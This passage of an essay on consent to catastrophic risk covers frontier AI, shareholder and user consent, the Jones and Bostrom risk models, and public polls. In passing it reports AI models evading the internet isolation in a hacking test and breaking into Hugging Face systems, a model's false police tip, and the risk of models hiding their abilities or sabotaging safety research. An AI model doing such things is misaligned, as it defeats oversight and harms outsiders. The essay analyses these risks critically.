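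He prefers reflective equilibrium, treating the theories as sources of different reasons, any of which may be relevant. Being unsure what is right can then itself be a reason to wait, take precautions or find another option. This is good advice about colliders. Kent thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps some careful preliminary experiments, could have lowered the bounds on the RHIC risk substantially. If a year's delay cut the risk of killing everyone from one in a million to one in ten million, it would save 7,200 lives in expectation. Expected value, rights, fairness and reasonable care each give a reason to accept the delay.

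Waiting would have been much harder to justify in July 1945, when people were dying every day in the war with Japan and the accelerator that could measure nitrogen fusion did not yet exist. Those who thought the bomb would shorten the war could argue that a delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The Japanese and others who were not asked might have weighed those lives differently.

Van de Poel also suggests adapting a method that Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, in which a decision maker imagines each possible outcome and asks whether her decision would still seem acceptable afterwards. If she is unsure which moral theory is right, she should try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under even one credible theory. But human extinction is unacceptable under nearly every theory, and even crossing the street has a tiny chance of causing it. The method therefore needs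 a probability below which she may ignore even extinction, and that threshold also differs between theories. Compton reportedly set his limit at three in a million. Kent's comparison with nuclear waste suggests a limit of one in a million billion per year, without counting people not yet born.

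## Frontier AI: consent by developers, investors and users

The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider put upper limits on the chance of disaster ranging from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000. Several people who build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 or more, yet continue to build it. Most of the people they may be endangering have not consented. But developers, investors and users have each arguably consented to something, since the developers chose this work, the investors bought shares after a written warning, and the users accepted the terms of service.

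### What people fear, and how likely they think it is

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the main fears in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warnings that AI models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". In the worst version of the second fear, machines become much more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended. Häggström cites the standard argument that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with us.

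Recent events have made this fear more concrete but have not settled whether it is justified. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 when the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start.

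Others reject talk of extinction altogether. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called the worries "made up". Ball says in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story on everyone else. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that such talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

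Even those who take the danger seriously disagree about its size. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gave one of the lower estimates.

| Who | When | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | 10 to 25% |
| Aaronson | 2023 | Human extinction in which the race to build generative AI plays a central part | About 2% |
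| Häggström | 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | Well into double digits |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |

These people were estimating different things. Amodei's estimate was for a catastrophe that could leave most people alive, and only Hubinger set a deadline. None of the figures comes from a record of past disasters or from a calculation that an outsider could check, as Kent checked the collider reviewers' bounds. They are carefully considered guesses, and a volunteer in a medical trial who was told that the risk was "somewhere between 2 and 25 per cent" on that basis would know little about what she was agreeing to.

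### Developers who expect danger and go ahead

Company leaders can't claim they were unaware of the danger. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke repeatedly in 2023 of a worst case of "lights out for all of us". In May of that year, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Altman said he agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that later that month both men urged world leaders to work together on governing AI, because it could outpace people's ability to control it.

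Developers have not stopped building frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and describes its core business plan as getting AI to improve AI. Anthropic warned in its S-1 prospectus that this kind of work could go wrong, since misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce flaws into future models (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

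If the sceptics are right about extinction, the companies are not endangering humanity in this way. But an executive who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and proceeds without good reason still acts badly, like the man who fired without checking whether his gun was loaded.

The people who do this work may well have consented to their own share of the risk. A safety researcher at Anthropic knows as much about the danger as anyone, and she could earn a good living elsewhere. But like a doctor who infects herself in her own experiment, she can waive only her own claim. She also can't escape the risk by quitting. A volunteer who leaves a trial before being infected avoids the infection, but Coxon is in as much danger from AI as he was before he resigned.

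Häggström compares Altman unfavourably with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing himself and the family in the back seat. The driver is reckless even to suggest it, but unlike Altman, he asks his passengers. AI developers face the risk themselves, which is some evidence that they think it worth taking. But they also stand to gain far more than most people, in money, fame and the satisfaction of having built the technology.

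### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger from AI, which he gave two weeks later. That estimate happened to be about 2 per cent too, and he thought it at least as likely that AI would play a central part in saving humanity.

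With 8 billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's Faust parameter may accurately describe his own preferences, but it doesn't give anyone permission to expose other people to that risk.

Häggström reads the parameter more broadly, as the chance of extinction below which a person would not want to halt AI development. He argues that if Altman used a 2 per cent limit to decide whether to release GPT-5, he could use it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors could use it for their own models. The risks would accumulate, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

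If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent, that chance is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35.

| Risk per release | 2% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 10 releases | 81.7% | 99.0% | 99.999% |
| Chance of surviving 35 releases | 49.3% | 96.6% | 99.997% |
| Chance of surviving 100 releases | 13.3% | 90.5% | 99.99% |
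| Releases until survival falls below one half | 35 | 693 | 693,147 |

Keeping the total risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent would require limiting the risk of each to about 1 in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose all the developers rely on the same theory of how to make AI safe, which has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the first release will kill everyone if it is. Surviving that release would show that the theory was right, so 35 releases would be no more dangerous than one. But a mistake that is harmless in this year's model could be fatal in a more capable one, so the risk could also accumulate faster than the formula implies, and limiting the risk of each release would not limit the total.

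Aaronson can accept all of this, because he would run a 2 per cent risk once, in return for the answers to everything. A slightly better chatbot is worth much less, and someone who would accept his 2 per cent risk for those answers could consistently refuse even a one-in-a-million risk for the chatbot.

Even a conscientious company would find it hard to keep within a limit on the total by itself. If OpenAI's releases had already used 1.5 of the 2 percentage points, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek would have to share the remaining 0.5, and none of them has the authority to divide it.

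### If the alternative is a less careful developer

The developers' best reply is that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Häggström traces this reasoning through the industry's history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, and thinks most of what is needed has to happen across the industry.

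The argument for joining can be a good one. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12 per cent if a careful company stays out of frontier AI and 10 per cent if it joins, because the other companies copy the safety methods it discovers. By joining, it saves 160 million lives in expectation. It would be strange to tell the company to stay out just to avoid being complicit in the risk.

But a new competitor can also make the others hurry. If that raised the risk to 13 per cent despite the better safety methods, joining would cause 80 million more deaths in expectation. The company has to estimate both effects, and it has an enormous financial interest in believing the first set of numbers. The industry's history isn't encouraging, because each new company added a competitor to the race, even though it may have been more careful than the last.

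Even with favourable numbers, this is an argument that the risk is acceptable, but it gives no reason to think anybody has agreed to it. Suppose a wildfire is heading for a village, and a farmer burns his neighbour's field to stop it. He may be right to do so, but he doesn't have her permission, and he owes her a new crop and an explanation. If he could have stopped the fire by asking the other farmers to help dig a trench, he was wrong to burn the field.

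An AI developer that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals should likewise be trying hard to get an agreement that binds all of them, because the justification fails if the others would stop too. Martindale reports that leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for external governance in September 2026. The argument requires this of them, but they give up little by calling for rules until somebody proposes one that would cost them money.

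Some people ask who gave the companies the right to release their models. Aaronson also responds by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody did, and few of us wish they had waited for permission. He also thinks that opponents of nuclear power, who were certain they were saving the world, made climate change worse by keeping the world dependent on fossil fuels. He is right that progress without consent can be acceptable and that refusal can do harm. But Gutenberg did not think printing had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. An inventor who believes that about his own machine needs a much stronger justification than one who expects it only to put some people out of work.

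### Who decides how much risk is too much

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies had mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how much harm they would accept. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, but not specify what chance of a biological attack it would accept with those safeguards in place. It could then release the model without ever deciding whether to accept a 0.01 per cent increase in that chance or a 1 per cent increase.

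Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a member of the public's risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If Hubinger is right, AI exposes every person on Earth to a risk of at least 1 per cent a year, a hundred times the British limit for a nuclear plant. His estimate is far less reliable than an engineer's estimate for a reactor, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the risk from AI would only just fall to that limit.

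Companies also measure much of the risk themselves. Häggström describes a framework OpenAI published in 2023, under which it rated its models' abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. The worst of a model's four ratings determined what OpenAI would allow itself to do with it. Anthropic publishes its own assessment of how much catastrophic risk its systems pose.

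Häggström doubts such tests can work. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model might hide some of its abilities. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI listed a model's ability to hide its skills among the risks it was still investigating. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the level of risk OpenAI will accept depends partly on its least careful competitor.

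The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is stricter, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must define and justify its own tiers of risk, which are based mainly on capabilities, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. Regulators can challenge the company's reasoning, but the Code doesn't give them a maximum probability of catastrophe to compare it with. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds the same gap in China and the United States, and concludes that no major regime has specified an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms.

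There is a strong case for having someone outside the company set the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define it, and that fixing a limit in advance would make it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. Only an outside body could also cap the total risk from all developers. Kent complained about the collider that expertise in building a machine gives nobody special authority over how much danger strangers should face from it, and the same applies to AI developers.

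The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model enables a biological attack killing a million people. Experts can then work out which capabilities would probably push the risk above that limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. The company no longer chooses the target, although the regulator still depends on rough guesses.

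Levy and Perl would separate the two jobs more sharply. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies, and statistical tests would then establish whether a system met it. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. It would be much less useful for catastrophic risks, because the tests measure ordinary errors and are not designed for deliberate attacks. As with pig organs, ruling out a tiny risk also takes a huge number of trials without a failure, and nobody can run even one trial of human extinction. Still, Levy and Perl are right that choosing the limit is a moral decision, separate from the technical work of checking whether a system meets it, which developers have the expertise to help with.

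### What a shareholder agrees to

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. According to ABC News, the company tells investors of concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not take appropriate precautions. Investors still bought the shares, and on 18 November the company priced 980 million of them at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) adds that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for members of the public.

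An investor who buys a share after receiving these warnings accepts that she may lose her money. If AI destroys Anthropic's reputation, she can't easily complain that she wasn't warned. American securities regulators declared the registration effective on the day Anthropic set the price, which allowed the sale to go ahead. That decision concerns whether a company has made the required disclosures, not whether the business is safe for investors, let alone for anyone else.

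Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus treats harms to the world as possible costs to Anthropic. A buyer therefore agrees to a financial risk. If consent covers an act only as it was described to the person, as it does for patients, buying a share doesn't waive even the buyer's own claim not to be killed. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly. If so, investors could read the whole document and still be poorly informed about the most serious risk.

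The demand for the shares is very weak evidence of whether the buyers found the risk of extinction acceptable. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. If she cares only about her savings, she can ignore this when choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond, because she couldn't spend the money from either if she were dead. Her small purchase also makes almost no difference to whether the disaster happens. She might therefore buy the shares even if she would vote to close the company.

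In a catastrophe with survivors, shareholders would lose money, but never more than they had paid for their shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before the sale, which brought in about $79 billion more. If its models caused $10 trillion of damage, all that money would cover about 2 per cent of it. Nolan quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Nearly all of the loss from the risk the shareholders chose to take would therefore fall on people who never bought a share.

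The new shareholders also could not easily stop the company if they changed their minds. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control indefinitely through a special class of shares. An ordinary shareholder can end her financial risk by selling, but she remains as exposed to a pandemic or a rogue AI as her neighbours.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to everybody else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public as well as the shareholders, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. The statement would be useful because it would give outsiders some of the information that investors now get. But the public would still have no way to refuse the risks comparable to an investor's choice not to invest.

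### The people who click "I agree"

Users consent more often than anyone else, usually without reading the terms. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, notes that an app's licence protects its developer rather than the user. His main example is a self-driving car, whose buyer signs forms that relieve the manufacturer of responsibility for much of what may go wrong. Nobody asks the pedestrians whom the car may hit for their consent.

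A user can consent to some of the risks to herself. If a programmer knows that an AI agent sometimes deletes files and still gives it access to her only copy of a novel, she can hardly say that the developer wronged her if it deletes the file. Her consent is weaker if the warning appeared only on page 40, or if her employer threatened to fire her for not using the agent. But these defects in consent are familiar, and developers can reduce them with clearer warnings and safer products.

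A user cannot waive other people's claims against being harmed, just as a transplant patient cannot waive her neighbours'. Many of the cases in Chakravorti's register of AI harms involve people who had not agreed to anything. In the Netherlands, a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged people who had never chosen to use it. ABC News reports that police officials in Philadelphia claim one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July 2026. The model's user could not have consented on behalf of whoever the tip concerned by accepting the terms of service. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from a test, so there was no user who might have agreed to it.

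Some harms from using AI reach people who did not consent to them. Chakravorti mentions a Polish doctor whose skills declined because of over-reliance on an algorithm. The doctor may have accepted that risk, but the patients who later need a diagnosis made without the algorithm have not.

A catastrophe would harm users and non-users alike. People sometimes reply that the public has accepted the danger by adopting AI so eagerly. The journalist Sigal Samuel considered and rejected this claim in a 2024 Vox essay on whether AI companies need our permission. The claim does have some support. Aaronson pointed out in early 2023 that 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT in the fastest product launch in the history of the internet. Nobody had forced them to, and they evidently thought they were better off with it.

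A person who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter has agreed, at most, to that chatbot, not to its maker using her subscription to build something that might kill her. She may not even know that the maker intends to build it. Suppose she pays Anthropic $240 a year. Mowshowitz reports that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate she provides about one part in 280 million of its income. Even if the danger rose in exact proportion to revenue, cancelling would reduce it by a negligible amount, and she would lose a useful tool. She therefore has good reason to keep paying even if she thinks the total risk is outrageous, so her subscription isn't evidence that she accepts it.

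### What behaviour reveals about acceptable risk

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the most influential attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. If so, accident statistics would reveal that balance, and nobody would need to ask people what they thought. Starr compared the benefits of activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity with the deaths per hour of exposure.

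He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, at roughly a thousand times the level they accept for risks that others impose on them. The ceiling for chosen risks seemed to be close to the risk of dying from disease, about one death per million hours. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

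Starr's results do not support the claim that using AI amounts to consenting to its risks. A 10 per cent chance of dying within ten years is slightly more than one death per million hours of exposure. If Hubinger is right, AI is therefore about as dangerous as the riskiest activities Starr thought people would choose. But people who have never used a computer bear the same risk, and for them it is about a thousand times higher than the level Starr thought people would accept from risks they had not chosen.

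An optimist could answer that, by Starr's cube rule, if AI is ten times as beneficial as the technologies he studied, its acceptable risk is a thousand times higher, which eliminates the excess. That argument relies on extending his curve far beyond the evidence for it. Starr fitted the curve to accidents that killed a few people at a time. Survivors could demand safety improvements afterwards, but this kind of trial and error, on which he relied, doesn't work if the first error kills everyone.

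His method also assumes that people find the risks they live with acceptable. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly and found that they thought many common activities were too dangerous as they were. People had been driving the cars and breathing the air they had because safer ones weren't available.

Aaronson came close to Starr's way of thinking when he asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm from chatbots reached 0.001 per cent of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so the threshold based on cars alone would be around 12 deaths a year. This test is sensible for products like toasters, but an otherwise harmless technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody each year would probably pass it for centuries.

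## Frontier AI: consent by the public

Users and shareholders cannot accept the risk of an AI catastrophe on other people's behalf, but the public as a whole might be able to accept it for itself. About 62 million people die every year, and many of them might live if a very capable AI found cures for their diseases. The AI might also make almost everyone much richer. If people understood the danger and still thought these benefits were worth the risk, stopping them would look as paternalistic as turning an informed volunteer away from a risky trial.

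AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed public consent to AI risk in a June 2025 comment on Matthew Barnett's forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He thinks AI companies are behaving irresponsibly, partly because their work could end with AI violently taking power from humans. He wrote that a substantial risk of such a takeover "could be acceptable" if people broadly consented to it in return for AI's potential benefits, but he doubted that they had.

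Whether informed people would consent depends on what they stand to gain and lose. An economist and a philosopher have each tried to calculate how large a risk it would be rational to take.

### Growth against extinction

In the first model from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. If people survive, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

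To compare growth with death, the model needs the value of a year of life, *v*(*c*), measured in years of consumption. American figures put a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If *g* is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction, society should keep running the AI as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*.

At a risk of 1 per cent, the first year of AI is worth having because it brings a gain of 10 per cent of a year's consumption and a loss equivalent to 6 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss doubles to 12 per cent while the gain stays the same, so society should never switch the AI on.

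As people get richer, money matters less to them and a year of life is worth more, so *v* rises until the two sides are equal. The parameter γ determines how fast *v* rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling halves the gap between that person's well-being and its maximum. The table assumes a yearly risk of 1 per cent, so society stops when *v* reaches 10.

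| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption afterwards, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

When γ is 1, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising *v* from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (*e*⁴ ≈ 55). That takes 40 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving those years is *e*^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. Under the model, it is therefore optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction when the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but no chance when it is 2 per cent. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", so the 33 per cent is not an estimate of the risk anybody should accept.

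A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Society should take it if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

When γ is 2 and growth is 10 per cent, this limit is 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the limit rises to 29 per cent, because the ceiling on well-being restricts the benefit of extra money but not of extra years of life.

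By the same formula, halving the death rate without extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent, whereas infinite wealth without longer lives would justify only 7.1 per cent. So if γ is 2 or more, the case for a large gamble depends almost entirely on medical gains. It would be much weaker if safer, more specialised AI could find most of the same cures.

### A risky operation on everyone

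*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today is going to die of something.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence defeated ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if

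(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would fall to 33.3 per cent. The answer also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the limit falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

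People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and there is no discounting, the optimal wait under Bostrom's formula is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent.

These waits are too short because he assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. This gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but implies 200 million deaths in the first year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the population. The first-year figure is too high because the assumption gives children the same chance of dying that year as old people.

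The error matters a lot in the eight-month example. Waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent, which saves 2 per cent of people in expectation. With a death rate of 2.5 per cent, about 2 per cent of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch, so a longer wait is hardly worthwhile. With the actual death rate, the figure is about 0.6 per cent. Using that rate in the formula, and allowing for the ageing of today's population, lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to about ten years.

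Bostrom's more elaborate models often favour reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, during which researchers could study the real system. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

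### Why a rational gamble is not an agreement

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon who calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission to perform it. She has strong reason to ask because, as Bostrom notes, whether the patient should have the operation depends on the patient's tolerance for risk and how much they value their later years, among other things.

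They are also reasons to doubt that one calculation could apply to everyone. Suppose superintelligence would give each person 20 more years. A woman of 80 with ten years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 67 per cent, but a boy of ten with seventy years left would gain only if the risk was below 22 per cent. A launch at a risk of 40 per cent would therefore raise her life expectancy but lower his. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and Jones likewise finds that people who consume little should be more willing to take the risk than the rich.

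People also care about more than how long they will live. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. A respondent agreed that people have such preferences, but pointed out that some also want their parents to live longer.

An earlier model suggests that the omission matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If everyone consented to the level of risk that was best for themselves, they could therefore agree to one too high for humanity.

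In both main models, a shared risk of extinction is also no worse than separate risks of death. Jones says that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to 10 per cent of the population dying, and that many people instinctively disagree. Bostrom lets his probability of doom stand for the share of people who die. If AI could give survivors 20 more years by killing 30 per cent of humanity at random, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so this would be acceptable under his simplest model. Hardly anybody would agree to it, and a government that did it could not defend itself by saying that each victim had faced a favourable gamble.

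The calculations could still help people decide whether to consent. For example, a voter who learned that the case for taking a large risk depends on longer lives would know to ask how likely they are. But her consent is only hypothetical until someone asks her and she agrees.

### What people have told pollsters

Actual opinion looks much more cautious. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a survey of 2,000 American adults, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives three results:

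- 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.
- 73 per cent wanted robust regulation.
- 5 per cent supported the present course of unregulated development.

A random sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain such a clear majority. The wording might explain part of it. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes the option that 5 per cent chose as "fast, unregulated development". Someone who likes fast development with light regulation would have had to choose another option. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, nonetheless claimed on the basis of this figure that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

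The institute released the poll alongside a short public Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could do this safely and controllably. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. They ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

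The statement sensibly makes public agreement necessary but not sufficient. Even if the public were enthusiastic, the ban would remain while scientists still disagreed about safety. But "buy-in" is closer to acceptance than to consent, and a company could win it with a good advertising campaign. The statement also does not specify which public must agree or by what majority.

The statement's supporters also made too much of the poll. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their work was acceptable, but that the institute had. The poll covered only 2,000 Americans. Still, critics of AI do not have to prove that the public has refused, because a person's claim not to be endangered holds until she waives it. Those who say the public has consented need evidence, and this poll provides none.

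Public approval can also rise without the danger falling. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or seeing humans as a threat. Each person rated fifteen of them on six-point scales. The average ratings of benefit and personal risk together accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how positively people viewed the 71 possibilities.

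Benefit mattered more than risk, with coefficients of 0.71 and −0.50. These are correlations, so they don't prove that promising greater benefits would change anyone's mind. But if they reflect how people weigh AI, a developer could win approval for a dangerous system by exaggerating its benefits.

Neither survey measured what chance of catastrophe people would tolerate. "Until it is safe" could mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Asking for a number would help only if people understood the difference between such risks, and a telephone interviewer has little time to explain it. A better survey would describe a specific bargain, such as ten extra years of life for everyone in return for a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and vary the terms to see when people change their answers.

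### What voters are not allowed to know

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but this alone doesn't rule out informed consent. A volunteer can agree to a poorly understood risk if the researchers admit how little they know. The public's consent is harder to call informed when companies and governments withhold some of what they know.

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to some of Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The public would want to know this before consenting, since faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR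 found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

Anthropic may well be right about that, and if so its secrecy makes everyone safer. But a good reason for withholding information doesn't enable the public to consent without it. A doctor might have a good reason not to tell a patient what is in a syringe, but the patient would still not have consented to the injection.

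Governments also withhold information. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose information about the framework.

The public doesn't need to see everything. Patients rely on drug regulators to read trial data for them, and METR played a similar part at Anthropic by examining evidence that outsiders could not see. But patients can find out what a drug regulator tests for, and they know it can keep a dangerous drug off the market. If inspectors review secret evidence for the public, the public should at least know what they check, what would make them object and whether anyone must act on their objections.

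### Nobody can opt out

An engineered virus or a hostile AI could still kill a woman who threw away her phone and moved to a cabin in Alaska to avoid AI. Green points out that nobody can escape these technologies, whether the harm is a doomsday scenario or a neighbour whom social media has radicalised. Even if the public voted freely to accept the risks of AI, the people who voted against would not be taking those risks voluntarily.

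Even people on the winning side of a vote might feel they had little choice. If American voters believe that China will build superintelligence anyway, they may vote to build it first because they think that is less dangerous, even though they would rather not face the risk at all. They might be right, but an American company could not cite their vote as proof that they were happy with the danger it was creating, because they were choosing between two dangers.

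The offer of a cure puts pressure on people as well. Someone who is dying of cancer or too poor to see a doctor may sensibly vote for a gamble that a healthy person would refuse. The cancer patient's vote seems as valid as consent to a risky operation, because nobody is withholding a safer cure. The poor person's vote is more troubling if existing medicine could treat them and richer people could easily pay for it. As Sparrow argued about pig organs, it is exploitative to offer people what they are already owed in return for accepting a catastrophic risk.

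### Four per cent of the people at risk

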